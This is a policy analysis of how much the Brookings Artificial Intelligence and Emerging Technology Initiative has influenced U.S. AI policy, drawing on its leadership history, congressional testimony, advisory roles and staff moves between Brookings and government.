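# The influence of the Brookings Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative on Washington AI policy

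## What the initiative is and how its influence can be judged

The Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative (the AIET Initiative) is a program of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies public policy and tries to bring its findings to policymakers. Brookings dates from 1916 and is one of the oldest and largest think tanks in the United States. It spent about $105 million in 2025 and lists more than 250 experts on its *Experts* page. It has five research programs: Governance Studies, Economic Studies, Foreign Policy, Global Economy and Development, and Brookings Metro, which studies cities and regions.

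The initiative spans these programs. In a news release about a new director, Brookings (2025) called it "institution-wide" and said it was founded in 2018. Its stated purpose is the good governance of new technologies, which it pursues through research and by bringing together technology and policy leaders.

Brookings' *A Blueprint for the Future of AI* (2018) was a series of papers in which scholars from across the institution each looked at AI in their own field, from the algorithms that assign children to schools to the uneven geography of automation. John R. Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings, wrote the introduction, which the law and technology blog beSpacific reprinted. He presented the series as part of "a new effort" and said that Brookings meant to lead in informing policymakers about emerging technologies. The initiative has kept this cross-institution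 approach. Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*, a biography of a former director, describes its work as support for efforts across Brookings on subjects such as discrimination, global inequality and democratic legitimacy.

Brookings now lists seven centers whose AI work the initiative connects:

- Center for Technology Innovation
- Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology
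- Center for Universal Education
- Africa Growth Initiative
- Center for Sustainable Development
- John L. Thornton China Center
- Center for Regulation and Markets

Only two of the seven have technology in their names. The others study education, development, Africa, regulation and China, and cover AI where it relates to those subjects. Brookings adds that the seven represent a broader network of its teams, so the list does not include everyone there who works on AI.

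Brookings also describes five research areas, in a sentence apiece. Five topic pages on its website, each of which opens with a description of the initiative, appear to supply their names:

- *AI Governance and its Impact on Democracy*: standards for transparency and accountability in how people govern AI.
- *Economic Transformation from AI*: policies and measures for AI's effect on economies and labor markets.
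- *Opportunities and Benefits of AI*: principles for making AI trustworthy and useful to human development.
- *AI's Impact on International and Geopolitical Dynamics*: rules that work across borders and reduce fragmentation between countries.
- *AI Innovations and Future Capabilities*: a watch on emerging technologies, with frameworks for evaluating them.

The initiative's remaining two projects are the "TechPolicy bridge" and the "AI capability hub". The bridge brings together people from technology, policy, civil society and universities. Brookings describes the hub mostly in the future tense, saying it will give Brookings scholars AI tools, data and help from technical analysts.

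### The directors and the gap between them

Chris Meserole, a fellow in the Foreign Policy program, led the initiative until October 2023. Meserole had earlier been its deputy director, according to *Dr. Chris Meserole*, an undated biography from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defense think tank. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) reports that on October 25, 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft appointed Meserole the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body for the safe development of the most capable AI models. The Forum's notice, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, listed director of the AIET Initiative as Meserole's most recent post.

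Jessica Brandt was the initiative's policy director and, according to Brookings' *Jessica Brandt*, a fellow in the Talbott Center, one of the seven listed above. She later went into government.

Brookings does not appear to have named a successor to Meserole, even an acting one. It advertised the job on July 30, 2024, nine months after the Forum's announcement. The advertisement, *Senior Fellow and Director, Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technology Initiative* (2024), listed a salary of $232,000 to $305,000 a year and placed the post in the Executive Office, outside the research programs. The initiative still had staff in the meantime. Derek Belle and Valerie Wirtschafter wrote a Brookings commentary, dated July 25, 2024, on what that year's election would mean for AI governance. The copy on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists Belle as the initiative's associate director and Wirtschafter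 as a fellow of both the Foreign Policy program and the initiative.

On January 30, 2025, Brookings announced the appointment of Elham Tabassi, who started on March 10. Tabassi came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where she was the lead author of the federal agency's AI Risk Management Framework. Brookings' *Elham Tabassi* page also lists her as a senior fellow in Global Economy and Development. Meserole and Brandt both belonged to Foreign Policy, so the leadership has moved from that research program to hers.

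That left the initiative without a named director for a little over sixteen months, which were busy ones for federal AI policy:

- On October 30, 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- In March 2024 the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI.
- In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, published a roadmap for AI legislation.
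- In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI.
- In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips. The same month President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office and signed a replacement three days later.

*What's in the Box*, a paper on AI transparency from the Bipartisan Policy Center, another Washington think tank, calls Biden's order a landmark and mentions it alongside Schumer's AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from outside experts. The forums ran from September to December 2023, and Meserole left during that period.

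Despite the vacancy, Meserole or Brandt could have influenced the executive order. Officials had been drafting it for months when Biden signed it, five days after the Forum announced Meserole's appointment, and any advice from either of them would have come earlier. If Brookings affected the later decisions, it did so through the initiative's remaining staff, work already in print, or scholars in the centers. The initiative may not deserve credit for those scholars' influence.

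### Who counts as the initiative

Any evidence of influence therefore raises the question of whose influence it is, and it helps to sort the people involved into three groups.

An *initiative officer*, such as Tabassi, is someone who holds, or at the time held, a post in the initiative itself. An *affiliated scholar* works in one of the seven listed centers without holding such a post, as does Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation. The term *other Brookings scholar* covers those who work on AI at Brookings outside those centers. One is Robert Puentes, the director of Brookings Metro, who took part in a July 2025 conversation about how workers can shape the use of generative AI, published as *Molly Kinder and Christy Hoffman discuss how workers can shape the use* (Hoffman, Kinder and Puentes 2025).

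Some cases fit more than one category. Brandt held a post in the initiative and a fellowship in a listed center at the same time, and counts as an initiative officer because the post is the closer tie. Joint work is harder to classify. In Brookings' *Understanding Pope Leo's AI encyclical* (2026), Turner Lee and Tabassi discuss the Pope's letter on AI together. No rule can determine how much of such a piece is the initiative's own, so it is fairest to call it shared. The list of centers is also current, so applying it to 2018 or 2019 involves some guesswork.

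The sorting makes a large difference to any count. The five topic pages show 20 recent items, 17 articles and three events, dated from July 2025 to July 2026. Tabassi, Belle or both wrote or co-wrote four of the articles, and Wirtschafter alone wrote another. None of the three wrote any of the other 12. For instance, all three articles on the page about opportunities and benefits concern children and schools, and Rebecca Winthrop of the Center for Universal Education wrote or co-wrote each of them. Crediting all 17 articles to the initiative's own staff would overstate their output more than threefold.

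An affiliated scholar's work is best credited to the scholar and the center unless there is evidence of what the initiative contributed to it. The case for a more generous count is that an office that exists to connect scholars may do its best work in other people's articles, by suggesting the subject, finding a co-author or paying for the research. Bylines don't show this help, and neither does a topic page that gathers articles after publication.

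### Access, uptake and effect

The other half of the problem is what to count as influence. The evidence comes in three strengths.

*Access* means that a policymaker gave a scholar a chance to be heard. Testimony to Congress, a seat on an advisory committee, a private briefing and a senator's appearance at a Brookings event all show access. The CNAS biography describes Meserole as regularly briefing government officials in the United States and Europe, which would show only access.

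*Uptake* means that the scholar's work appears in what the government produces. The most obvious form is a policy citation, a reference in a government document to a think tank's publication. Another form is copied language, which is sometimes stronger evidence of influence because officials may cite a paper for show but rarely borrow a definition unless they intend to use it.

*Effect* means that a decision would have gone differently without the scholar's advice. Nobody can observe this directly, because the decision without that advice never happened.

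A scholar can have access to lawmakers without affecting what they do. Suppose that a Senate committee's staff draft a bill requiring employers to test AI hiring tools for bias before using them. Six weeks later, when the chair already has the votes, a Brookings scholar testifies in favor of this requirement. The staff invited her because they knew from her articles that she agreed with them. A month after the hearing, the committee approves the bill with the requirement in it. The bill would have been the same without her testimony, even though the timing makes it look like her success.

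Committees choose their witnesses, and officials tend to consult people whose views they find useful, so one would expect advice and outcomes to agree even if the advice changed nothing. The same doubt applies less strongly to uptake, because an agency that has already made up its mind may look for a respectable source to cite. Several think tanks may also have made the same recommendation. If CNAS or Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had also made it to the same official, the decision might have been the same even if one of the think tanks had said nothing.

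These are grades of evidence, and influence need not pass through them in order. An official may cite a paper without meeting its author, and a scholar may change an official's mind in a conversation that no document records. Counting hearings and citations can therefore miss influence as well as exaggerate it. Better evidence is a pair of dated drafts that differ on the point the scholar raised, or an official's account of what changed and why. But drafts rarely become public, and officials have reasons to be gracious about people who helped them. A reasonable standard is that the advice came before the decision and was specific enough to recognize in the result, and that someone in government confirms the connection.

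Brookings has made a similar distinction about the influence of the Pope's encyclical. Its summary of the conversation between Turner Lee and Tabassi says the encyclical is unlikely to drive AI legislation but is influencing the foundation of conversations about AI in the technology world. This claim is modest and believable, and one could make it about much think tank work.

Brookings says on the initiative's page that its research is "informing decisions in boardrooms and capitals worldwide". This could mean that somebody read a paper before deciding, which shows access, or that the paper changed the decision. The text that follows doesn't clarify which. Brookings goes on to discuss the need for coordination among people who seldom meet, then the TechPolicy bridge and the planned capability hub, which are ways to reach decision-makers and improve research. The page doesn't identify any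 law, agency rule or company policy that the research informed, or any official who used it to make a decision.

The web page gives no examples to support the claim, so evidence has to come from elsewhere, in hearing transcripts, committee rosters, the careers of the initiative's staff and references in government documents. The missing examples do not prove the claim false, because organizations use such pages to attract partners and donors, and few footnote them.

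## Testimony, advisory seats and events

### How Congress chooses its witnesses

Witnesses need an invitation to testify at a congressional hearing. Committee staff look for possible witnesses and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter of invitation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Committees generally try to hear a range of views, though they may choose witnesses who all agree. Most invited witnesses accept because a hearing is a good place to publicize their views.

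The majority party runs the hearing, and the minority usually gets some of the witnesses it asks for. A House rule also lets the minority call its own witnesses on at least one day if most of the committee's minority members ask the chair before the hearing ends. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), members rarely have to use this rule because the two sides normally agree on the witness list in advance. The Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations. A *minority witness* is a person who testifies at the minority's request.

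Testimony is stronger evidence of influence when the majority invited the witness, because the majority decides which bills advance and can act on the advice immediately. A minority witness supplies arguments to members who will probably lose the vote. Those arguments can still have an effect later if the minority wins control of the committee or a member of the majority agrees with them.

### The record in Congress

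Brookings scholars made at least seven appearances before Congress between 2020 and 2026 that dealt with AI, if only in passing:

| Date | Scholar | Body | Invited by | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 10, 2020 | Darrell West | House Budget Committee | Not recorded (Democratic chair) | Affiliated scholar |
| May 3, 2023 | Jessica Brandt | Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee | Not recorded (Democratic chair) | Initiative officer |
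| Nov. 1, 2023 | Anton Korinek | Senate AI Insight Forum, workforce | Bipartisan group of senators | Affiliated scholar |
| Nov. 8, 2023 | Jessica Brandt | Senate AI Insight Forum, elections | Bipartisan group of senators | Initiative officer |
| Feb. 6, 2024 | Norman Eisen | House Judiciary select subcommittee | Not recorded (Republican chair) | Other Brookings scholar |
| Sept. 17, 2025 | Nicol Turner Lee | House Oversight subcommittee | Democrats, then the minority | Affiliated scholar |
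| March 3, 2026 | Mark Muro | Senate Commerce subcommittee | Not recorded (Republican chair) | Other Brookings scholar |

The labels for West and Korinek are judgment calls. West ran Governance Studies, the research program that includes the Center for Technology Innovation, and Korinek is a University of Virginia economist who published his Brookings work on AI through the Center for Regulation and Markets. Regardless of how they are labeled, Brandt is the only person on the list who held a post in the initiative.

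The last three witnesses also told Congress that they spoke for themselves. Muro's disclaimer was the fullest, covering Brookings' other scholars, employees, officers and trustees. Such disclaimers are routine at Brookings, which takes no institutional positions, but they are a further reason not to attribute these witnesses' recommendations to the initiative.

West appeared before the House Budget Committee, which could do little about AI. The printed record of the hearing, *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, and the Workforce* (2021), opens with a dispute over whether the committee should be holding it. John Yarmuth, the Democratic chair, wanted to prepare for automation after the pandemic. Steve Womack, the senior Republican, called AI an interesting and important topic but "not the mandate of this Committee", whose job was to write a budget resolution. He complained that the Democrats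 had not produced one for two years.

West shared the panel with the economists Susan Athey of Stanford and Daron Acemoglu of MIT, and with Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET. Each witness had five minutes, which gave Brookings and CSET equal access that afternoon, but Matheny also had access through his seat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to recommend policy.

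Brandt's testimony in May 2023 was about propaganda. In her written statement, Brookings' *An information strategy for the United States* (2023), she argued that the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which oversees Voice of America, should do more to compete with Russian and Chinese state media. Her one proposal on AI was that the government consider using it to translate good journalism into more languages. Her main recommendation was to spend more on Latin America. Voice of America had none of its 12 overseas bureaus there, and its division for the region had a budget of slightly more than $10 million, less than a quarter of the East Asia and Pacific division's.

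Senator Tim Kaine took up this advice before Brandt had spoken. He cited her written testimony to the agency's chief executive, Amanda Bennett, and asked whether the agency had enough money for Latin America. Bennett said it did not, according to the U.S. Senate's transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-60*. It is unusual for a senator to put a recommendation from a witness's written statement directly to the official in charge. But Bennett was there to defend a budget request $59 million above the previous year's, so she had good reason to agree. The exchange is also not evidence of influence on AI policy, even though Brandt testified under the initiative's name.

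Brandt's curriculum vitae (2023) lists one more appearance, before a House Homeland Security subcommittee that June, on threats from foreign states in Latin America. Its title suggests that it was not about AI either.

Schumer's AI Insight Forums were a better opportunity. He ran them with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich to prepare for legislation. In *Anton Korinek's statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, Korinek (2023) urged the senators to plan for several scenarios, including some in which AI could automate most work within 5 to 20 years.

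A week later Brandt (2023), in *Statement of Jessica Brandt*, warned the forum on elections about four risks from generative AI:

- deepfakes, such as robocalls that discourage people from voting
- floods of unique text that could mislead officials about what voters want
- propaganda better tailored to its readers
- a general loss of belief that anything is true

She expected AI to worsen existing threats more than create new ones. She appeared two weeks after the announcement that Meserole was leaving, so the initiative was represented even without a director.

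Schumer's group published its roadmap the following May and encouraged the use of watermarks and provenance records, which show where a piece of media came from, for AI-generated election material. Brandt had already spoken in favor of provenance tools, but her advice was too general to recognize in the roadmap. She proposed no bill or rule and said only that engineers could continue work they were already doing. More than a hundred other people also spoke at the nine forums, and many of them knew about the same tools.

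Eisen's appearance had less to do with AI policy. In *Testimony of Ambassador Norman L. Eisen (Ret.)* (2024), he discussed AI and the First Amendment before a panel that Republicans had set up to investigate what they called the weaponization of the federal government. He had served as a lawyer for House Democrats in President Trump's first impeachment, and Democrats probably invited him.

### Turner Lee and the state AI laws

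When Turner Lee testified in September 2025, industry groups still wanted a moratorium on state AI regulation, although the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican, chaired the hearing, and the other two witnesses came from the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), lists Turner Lee as the minority witness.

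Kinsey Fabrizio, the trade group's president, asked for a ten-year pause in enforcing state and local AI laws. She said that legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year and that small companies could not keep up. Turner Lee replied that states were acting because Congress had not, and that 38 states had enacted over a hundred measures since January. She wanted Congress to require human oversight, disclosure and independent audits of automated decisions, and to leave the states free to protect consumers in the meantime.

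She took her examples from both parties' states. Broadband Breakfast's report on the hearing, *Lawmakers Warned of Risks in Chilling State AI Regulation* (2025), mentions a Texas settlement over deceptive claims about AI in hospitals and a $2.5 million Massachusetts settlement with a student loan company over its automated lending decisions. Including Texas was sensible for a minority witness, since the state has a Republican attorney general.

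The Republicans asked Fabrizio about state laws. Mace asked her why the moratorium mattered and agreed that a patchwork of rules makes it hard to do business. Eric Burlison asked her about differing state privacy laws. Nobody asked Turner Lee about state laws, so she raised them herself in the second round, when Mace asked what would happen if the United States failed to outpace China. Turner Lee said that state attorneys general were trying to keep people's grandmothers safe from AI. Mace replied with a story about a scam email she had received and soon moved on to the next member.

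The Democrats questioned Turner Lee on other matters. Shontel Brown, their senior member, asked about worker training and the AI Equity Lab, a Brookings project on bias in AI. Brown also submitted written questions for Turner Lee after the hearing. Suhas Subramanyam asked about layoffs. No one in the transcript, including Turner Lee, mentions the AIET Initiative.

Turner Lee agreed with Republicans on some points, including that China was the greatest threat and that AI could make individual workers more productive. She also agreed with Burlison on privacy. After he said that the federal government might need tighter control over personal data, he called on her, and she said that the country was "way overdue" for a national privacy standard. Fabrizio wanted a federal privacy law too, but one that would override state laws, so the agreement did not help Turner Lee's main argument.

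Turner Lee's testimony came too late to affect the Senate vote, and the next big decision went against her position. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and told the White House to propose a federal framework to replace them, according to *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) from Legis1, a news site about Congress. The article also quotes Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, at a January 2026 hearing: "We cannot tell states to stand down from protecting their kids." That is close to Turner Lee's position, but Democratic senators had voted against the moratorium before she testified. She had access to lawmakers, but there is no sign that they took up her ideas.

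### Muro's adoption platform

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd* (2026) lists Muro alongside executives from Rad AI, Siemens and Agility Robotics for "Less Hype, More Help", a hearing on useful applications of AI. The notice gives his affiliation as the Metropolitan Policy Program, an older name for Brookings Metro, which is not among the initiative's seven centers.

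Muro (2026), in *Written statement*, asked Congress to build a national platform to help people and businesses adopt AI. It had five parts:

- *Research*: more public money, especially for universities, and wider access to computing power.
- *Regional clusters*: new federal technology hubs devoted to AI, outside the usual places.
- *Talent*: visa reform and AI training for ordinary workers as well as specialists.
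- *Infrastructure*: faster permits for power and data centers, with benefits for the towns that host them.
- *Worker security*: retraining, wage insurance, health care that does not depend on one employer, and temporary income for displaced workers.

Muro's strongest evidence was on research funding. Federal spending on AI research rose from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $3.32 billion in 2025, while Matheny's former commission had recommended that non-defense spending reach $32 billion by 2026. Muro also tried to appeal to the majority by quoting Vice President Vance on higher wages and reminding senators that the national AI research institutes dated from Trump's first term.

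The statement drew on years of work at Brookings, and 13 of its 21 notes cite Brookings research. Muro co-wrote all of the cited publications, with colleagues such as Shriya Methkupally and Molly Kinder. The proposal for temporary income goes back to a paper he published with Joseph Parilla in 2017, the year before the initiative began. Little of this work can be credited to the initiative, because it came from Muro's own research program.

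In the newsletter Nimitz Tech's summary of the hearing, *Less Hype, More Help* (2026), every answer from Muro follows a question from one of four Democratic senators: Tammy Baldwin, Lisa Blunt Rochester, Maria Cantwell or Jacky Rosen. They asked about data centers, training, basic science and AI literacy, and Baldwin asked a second question about apprenticeships. Ted Budd, the Republican chair, asked the companies how government data could help them. His office's press release, *Senator Budd Chairs Subcommittee Hearing to Evaluate Innovative Deployment of AI* (2026), quotes exchanges with two of the executives and does not name Muro. This suggests that the Democrats invited him, though the witness list does not confirm it.

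Baldwin's first question, which came closest to one of Muro's proposals, was what local officials should demand from data center developers. Muro suggested offering faster permits in return for investment in local research, training and energy. This advice is more immediately useful to mayors than to Congress.

No senator in the summary offered to turn Muro's platform into a bill. Budd already had a bill with the Democrat John Fetterman to create a network of automated laboratories that use AI, and the committee had approved it in February, before Muro testified. Any later success will also be hard to trace to Muro, because much of his plan would extend existing programs, such as the regional technology hubs and the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives researchers computing power and data. If Congress expands them, the agencies that run them and the universities that benefit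 will have asked for it too.

Wrong dates can also distort a count of testimony. Brookings' *How the U.S. can maintain its edge in AI* (2026), its summary of the statement, puts the hearing in March 2025, a year too early.

### Hearings without Brookings

Congress held many other hearings on AI and work in 2026, and Brookings was not an automatic choice. On July 29 a Senate subcommittee on employment heard from five witnesses, none from Brookings, according to ACTE's *HELP Committee Holds Hearing on the Impact of AI on the Workforce* (2026), a report from an association for career and technical education:

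- Ken Clark of EmployIndy, a workforce group in Indianapolis
- Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center
- Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University
- Jonathan Liebert of the Better Business Bureau of Southern Colorado
- Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, which promotes jobs for people without degrees

Two of the five witnesses came from Indiana, the home state of Senator Jim Banks, who took part in the hearing. Unlike a national think tank, local employers and training groups can offer a senator a witness from his home state. Mercatus was the only research center there with a role similar to that of Brookings, and its views on regulation are closer to those of the Republican majority.

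Muro's March statement cited forthcoming research by Brookings and Opportunity@Work on how AI could close off routes to better jobs. Heck may have brought some of that work to the July hearing, and a count of Brookings witnesses would miss it.

Other groups had less access than Brookings. Legis1's *House Panel Pushes Employer-Led Training as AI Reshapes the American Workforce* (2026) reports that on March 4, the day after Muro testified, a House committee heard four witnesses on AI and job training, none of them from a union or a group that speaks for workers. Hearings on AI are also frequent, which makes any one appearance less remarkable. On January 14 alone, two House committees discussed AI, one on students and workers and the other on the administration's AI Action Plan, according to *Congress Debates How to Build an AI-Ready America* (2026), an article from FABBS, a federation of behavioral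 science societies.

### Advice to agencies

Agencies can act on advice without a new law from Congress. On January 31, 2023, Alex Engler, then a Brookings fellow in Governance Studies and later a government official, testified at a hearing on AI in hiring and other employment decisions. The hearing was held by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against job discrimination. That May the commission published guidance on how to check whether AI tools used in these decisions screen out protected groups.

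The timing is consistent with Engler having had some influence, but the commission had started its AI program in 2021 and had already issued guidance on disability in 2022. It also heard many other experts that day. The commission removed its AI documents, including the guidance, from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration.

Turner Lee had a more formal role at the Department of Homeland Security, which named her to its new AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. The board's 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Biden's executive order had called for the board, which was to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

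In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that set out what cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments should each do to keep these systems safe. This is better evidence of influence than a hearing, because Turner Lee, a Brookings scholar, sat on the board that helped shape the framework. How much she contributed is unknown, and compliance was voluntary. Two months later the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. Her seat should be credited to her and her center, since the initiative had no officer on the board.

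### Events

Brookings chooses the speakers at its own events, and some panels include no officials. In July 2023 Brandt moderated a webinar with Meserole, Samm Sacks of Yale and New America, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford, which Brookings published as *The geopolitics of generative AI* (2023). The webinar is one of the few events that clearly belong to the initiative, because both of the initiative's leading officers took part. The initiative appears in the transcript as the "Emergency Technology Initiative", so a search for the correct name could miss the event.

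In October 2021 Brookings held a conversation with Alondra Nelson, then a deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). That month OSTP announced that it would draft an AI bill of rights, and it published a blueprint a year later. Officials often visit think tanks to explain a plan and win support for it. Without evidence that Nelson took something from the discussion back to OSTP, the event shows only that Brookings had access to her.

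The Forum for Cooperation on AI had a better chance of affecting policy. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, have run it since 2020 as a series of discussions among experts and officials from the United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and Singapore. Cameron Kerry of the Center for Technology Innovation and Joshua Meltzer of Global Economy and Development led it for Brookings, so it was at least partly the work of an affiliated center. In October 2021 the forum published recommendations for closer cooperation on AI, including on standards.

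In December 2022 the United States and the European Union adopted a joint roadmap that called for common terms and cooperation on AI standards. The two had already agreed to cooperate on AI in September 2021, a month before the forum's recommendations came out, though officials who had attended the forum may well have found its work useful.

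## Staff who moved between Brookings and government

A scholar who takes a government job can write policy instead of commenting on it. She can work on a draft for months rather than address a committee for five minutes as a witness. She brings her ideas and can still ask former colleagues for a paper or an expert at short notice.

However, an official has to follow the administration's agenda. The White House tends to hire people who already agree with it, so a policy that resembles an official's old articles may show only why she got the job. Other offices also review most important drafts and can remove a junior official's proposal. To credit a think tank with an official's work, one would want an idea that she published before she joined the government, that the administration had not already planned, and that later appeared in a policy she worked on.

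Two Brookings scholars who wrote about AI, Alex Engler and Jessica Brandt, joined the Biden administration in the months around its AI executive order of October 30, 2023. Only Brandt was an officer of the initiative.

### Alex Engler at the White House

Engler had worked as a data scientist for ten years, including in Congress and the District of Columbia's government. Like Darrell West, he belonged to Governance Studies and is best counted as an affiliated scholar. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Welcoming Our New Staff* (2025), he went from Brookings to OSTP as assistant director of AI policy. He then became director for democracy and technology at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president. He now runs a research center at the university.

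He probably started at OSTP in October 2023 or later. OSTP (2023) did not include him on its staff list for October 2, and a week later Brookings published his article on how regulators can find harmful algorithms, *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023).

Engler's title was less senior than it sounds. The October list has more than 30 assistant directors, for subjects from nanotechnology to the polar regions. A former White House aide told the newsletter Statecraft that the president's aides have three ranks, and that "assistant to the president" is the highest and rarest. At OSTP, only the director, Arati Prabhakar, held that rank. Olivia Zhu, a senior policy advisor on the October list, later appeared with the same title as Engler, assistant director for AI policy, in SCTE's *Speaker Lineup*, the program of a cable industry conference.

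### Engler's proposals and White House policy

Engler had published detailed proposals just before he left Brookings, which makes him a good test of whether ideas move with people. Engler (2023), in *Proposing the CASC*, asked Congress to let agencies write binding rules for algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a mortgage or medical care. He called this the Critical Algorithmic System Classification (CASC). Before regulating a type of algorithm, an agency would have to show that it met three criteria:

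- It could harm people's access to health care, economic opportunity or essential services.
- It affected a very large number of people, or a high proportion of a particular group, such as teachers.
- It worked in an area that the agency already regulated, such as housing for the housing department.

Agencies would also gain the power to subpoena data, code and models. In the FedScoop interview *A new idea for AI regulation*, Engler gave hiring as an example. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could investigate the companies that make and use hiring software, then set minimum standards for its accuracy and fairness.

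Engler and most of the experts he had consulted did not think this was the best solution. He preferred updating each civil rights and consumer protection law, but considered that too difficult politically. He admitted that the rules would take years to write and lag behind new uses of AI. But he thought the CASC would work better than a new AI agency, which would leave two regulators in charge of the same kind of decision, one when a human made it and the other when an algorithm did. He told FedScoop that he expected some offices to consider the plan seriously in the run-up to Schumer's forums.

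Engler's October article offered regulators who did not want to wait for Congress five ways to learn about algorithms: disclosure rules, audits, "sandboxes" in which companies develop a system in contact with the regulator, private firms that test AI, and complaints from whistleblowers and the public. He also urged regulators to catalog the algorithms in their field and hire technical staff.

Engler could have joined OSTP no more than four weeks before Biden signed his executive order. The order covered some of Engler's subjects, since its eight priorities included civil rights and consumer protection, according to Just Security's *Experts React* (2023). But other people had been working on it for months. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to Biden, played an integral role in drafting it, according to the Commerce Department statement in AP's *Biden administration names a director of the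 new AI Safety Institute*. Conrad Stosz of the White House budget office told MeriTalk, a government technology site, that he also helped shape the order, and he credited a team at his office with the March 2024 memo on agencies' own use of AI.

The main proposals compare with federal policy as follows:

| Engler's proposal | Closest policy while he served | What came earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoenas for data, code and models | None, because only Congress can grant this power | No general power of this kind |
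| Binding rules for algorithms in hiring, housing and health care | Safeguards for agencies' own high-risk uses of AI, March 2024 | The budget office published a draft on November 1, 2023 |
| Regulators catalog the algorithms in their field | Agencies list their own uses of AI | Trump ordered such lists in December 2020 |
| Regulators hire technical staff | A government-wide drive to recruit AI experts | Biden's order started it on October 30, 2023 |

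The memo is the closest match. It required safeguards for AI that screens tenants, values homes or helps choose whom to hire, all of which were among Engler's examples. But OSTP's blueprint for an AI bill of rights had used similar examples in October 2022. And the memo applied to the government, whereas Engler mainly wanted to regulate private companies.

The budget office published a draft of the memo in November and the final version in March, so Engler's influence might show in the changes between them. One change, unrelated to his proposals, moved the deadline for agencies to put the safeguards in place from August to December 2024. Even a change he would have liked would be hard to credit to him, because members of the public had commented on the draft and the budget office made the final decisions.

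Engler may well have helped carry out the executive order and, based on the dates, could have advised on the memo. But his most distinctive idea, the CASC, needed a law that Congress never passed. His work at the National Security Council is harder to judge, since the council does little of its business in public.

His research had also reached federal advisers while he was still at Brookings. NAIAC (2023), a committee that advises the president on AI, cited his report comparing European and American regulation in a note on how to define high-risk AI. It was one of several citations in the note.

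### Jessica Brandt in the intelligence community

Brandt became director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center in late 2023, after she appeared at the Senate forum on November 8. The center was part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. According to ODNI's *Director, Foreign Malign Influence Center*, the center's job was to identify and assess attempts by foreign governments and others to interfere in American democracy.

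The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Welcomes Jessica Brandt and Michael Werz as Senior Fellows* says Brandt was the center's first director and reported directly to the Director of National Intelligence. She led the response to foreign influence during the 2024 election, including operations that used AI, and rebuilt contacts with technology companies. She also changed how the center informed the public about threats.

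Brandt is the initiative's best example of a move into government, because she held one of its two leading posts and her new job was on the subject of her research. At least one of her views matches what the government later said. She had told senators that AI would probably worsen existing threats more than it would create new ones. In September 2024 intelligence officials said publicly that AI was helping foreign governments speed up their influence operations but had not yet transformed them.

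Brandt's view may have affected how officials framed that judgment, but many researchers held the same view. Intelligence assessments draw on secret evidence and the work of several agencies, so officials could easily have reached the same conclusion under another director. The center's task was to assess threats, so she had little say over the rules for AI companies.

Brandt's work at the center may not last, because in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced plans to close it and move its core work elsewhere in the office. Brandt is now a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a rival think tank that benefits from what she learned in government.

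### Officials who joined Brookings

Tabassi moved in the opposite direction, from NIST to the initiative. Her best-known work at NIST is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that helps organizations find, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. In a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress directed NIST to produce the framework. NIST published it in January 2023, more than two years before Tabassi joined Brookings.

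The framework's adoption is therefore not the initiative's achievement. Brookings (2025) lists the framework among her accomplishments at NIST and does not claim its adoption for the initiative. Mark Latonero, who moved from NIST to the White House in early 2023, said he had also worked on the framework with the agency's Trustworthy and Responsible AI team, according to MeriTalk's *OSTP Taps Mark Latonero for New Role at National AI Initiative Office*. A careless count could easily credit the initiative with the framework, because an official who cites it today is citing the work of the initiative's current director.

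Brookings scholars were part of the framework's audience. Engler's April 2023 Brookings report, *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, listed the framework among American investments in managing AI without regulation, along with research funding and tests of facial recognition software.

Tabassi brought the initiative experience and contacts. She had spent more than 25 years in the civil service, under presidents of both parties. She was the first federal coordinator for AI standards, managed the work of the committee that cited Engler, and served as vice chair of an OECD working party on AI governance. These connections should make it easier for her to get officials to listen. If NIST revised the framework to include something she first proposed at Brookings, the initiative would deserve some of the credit.

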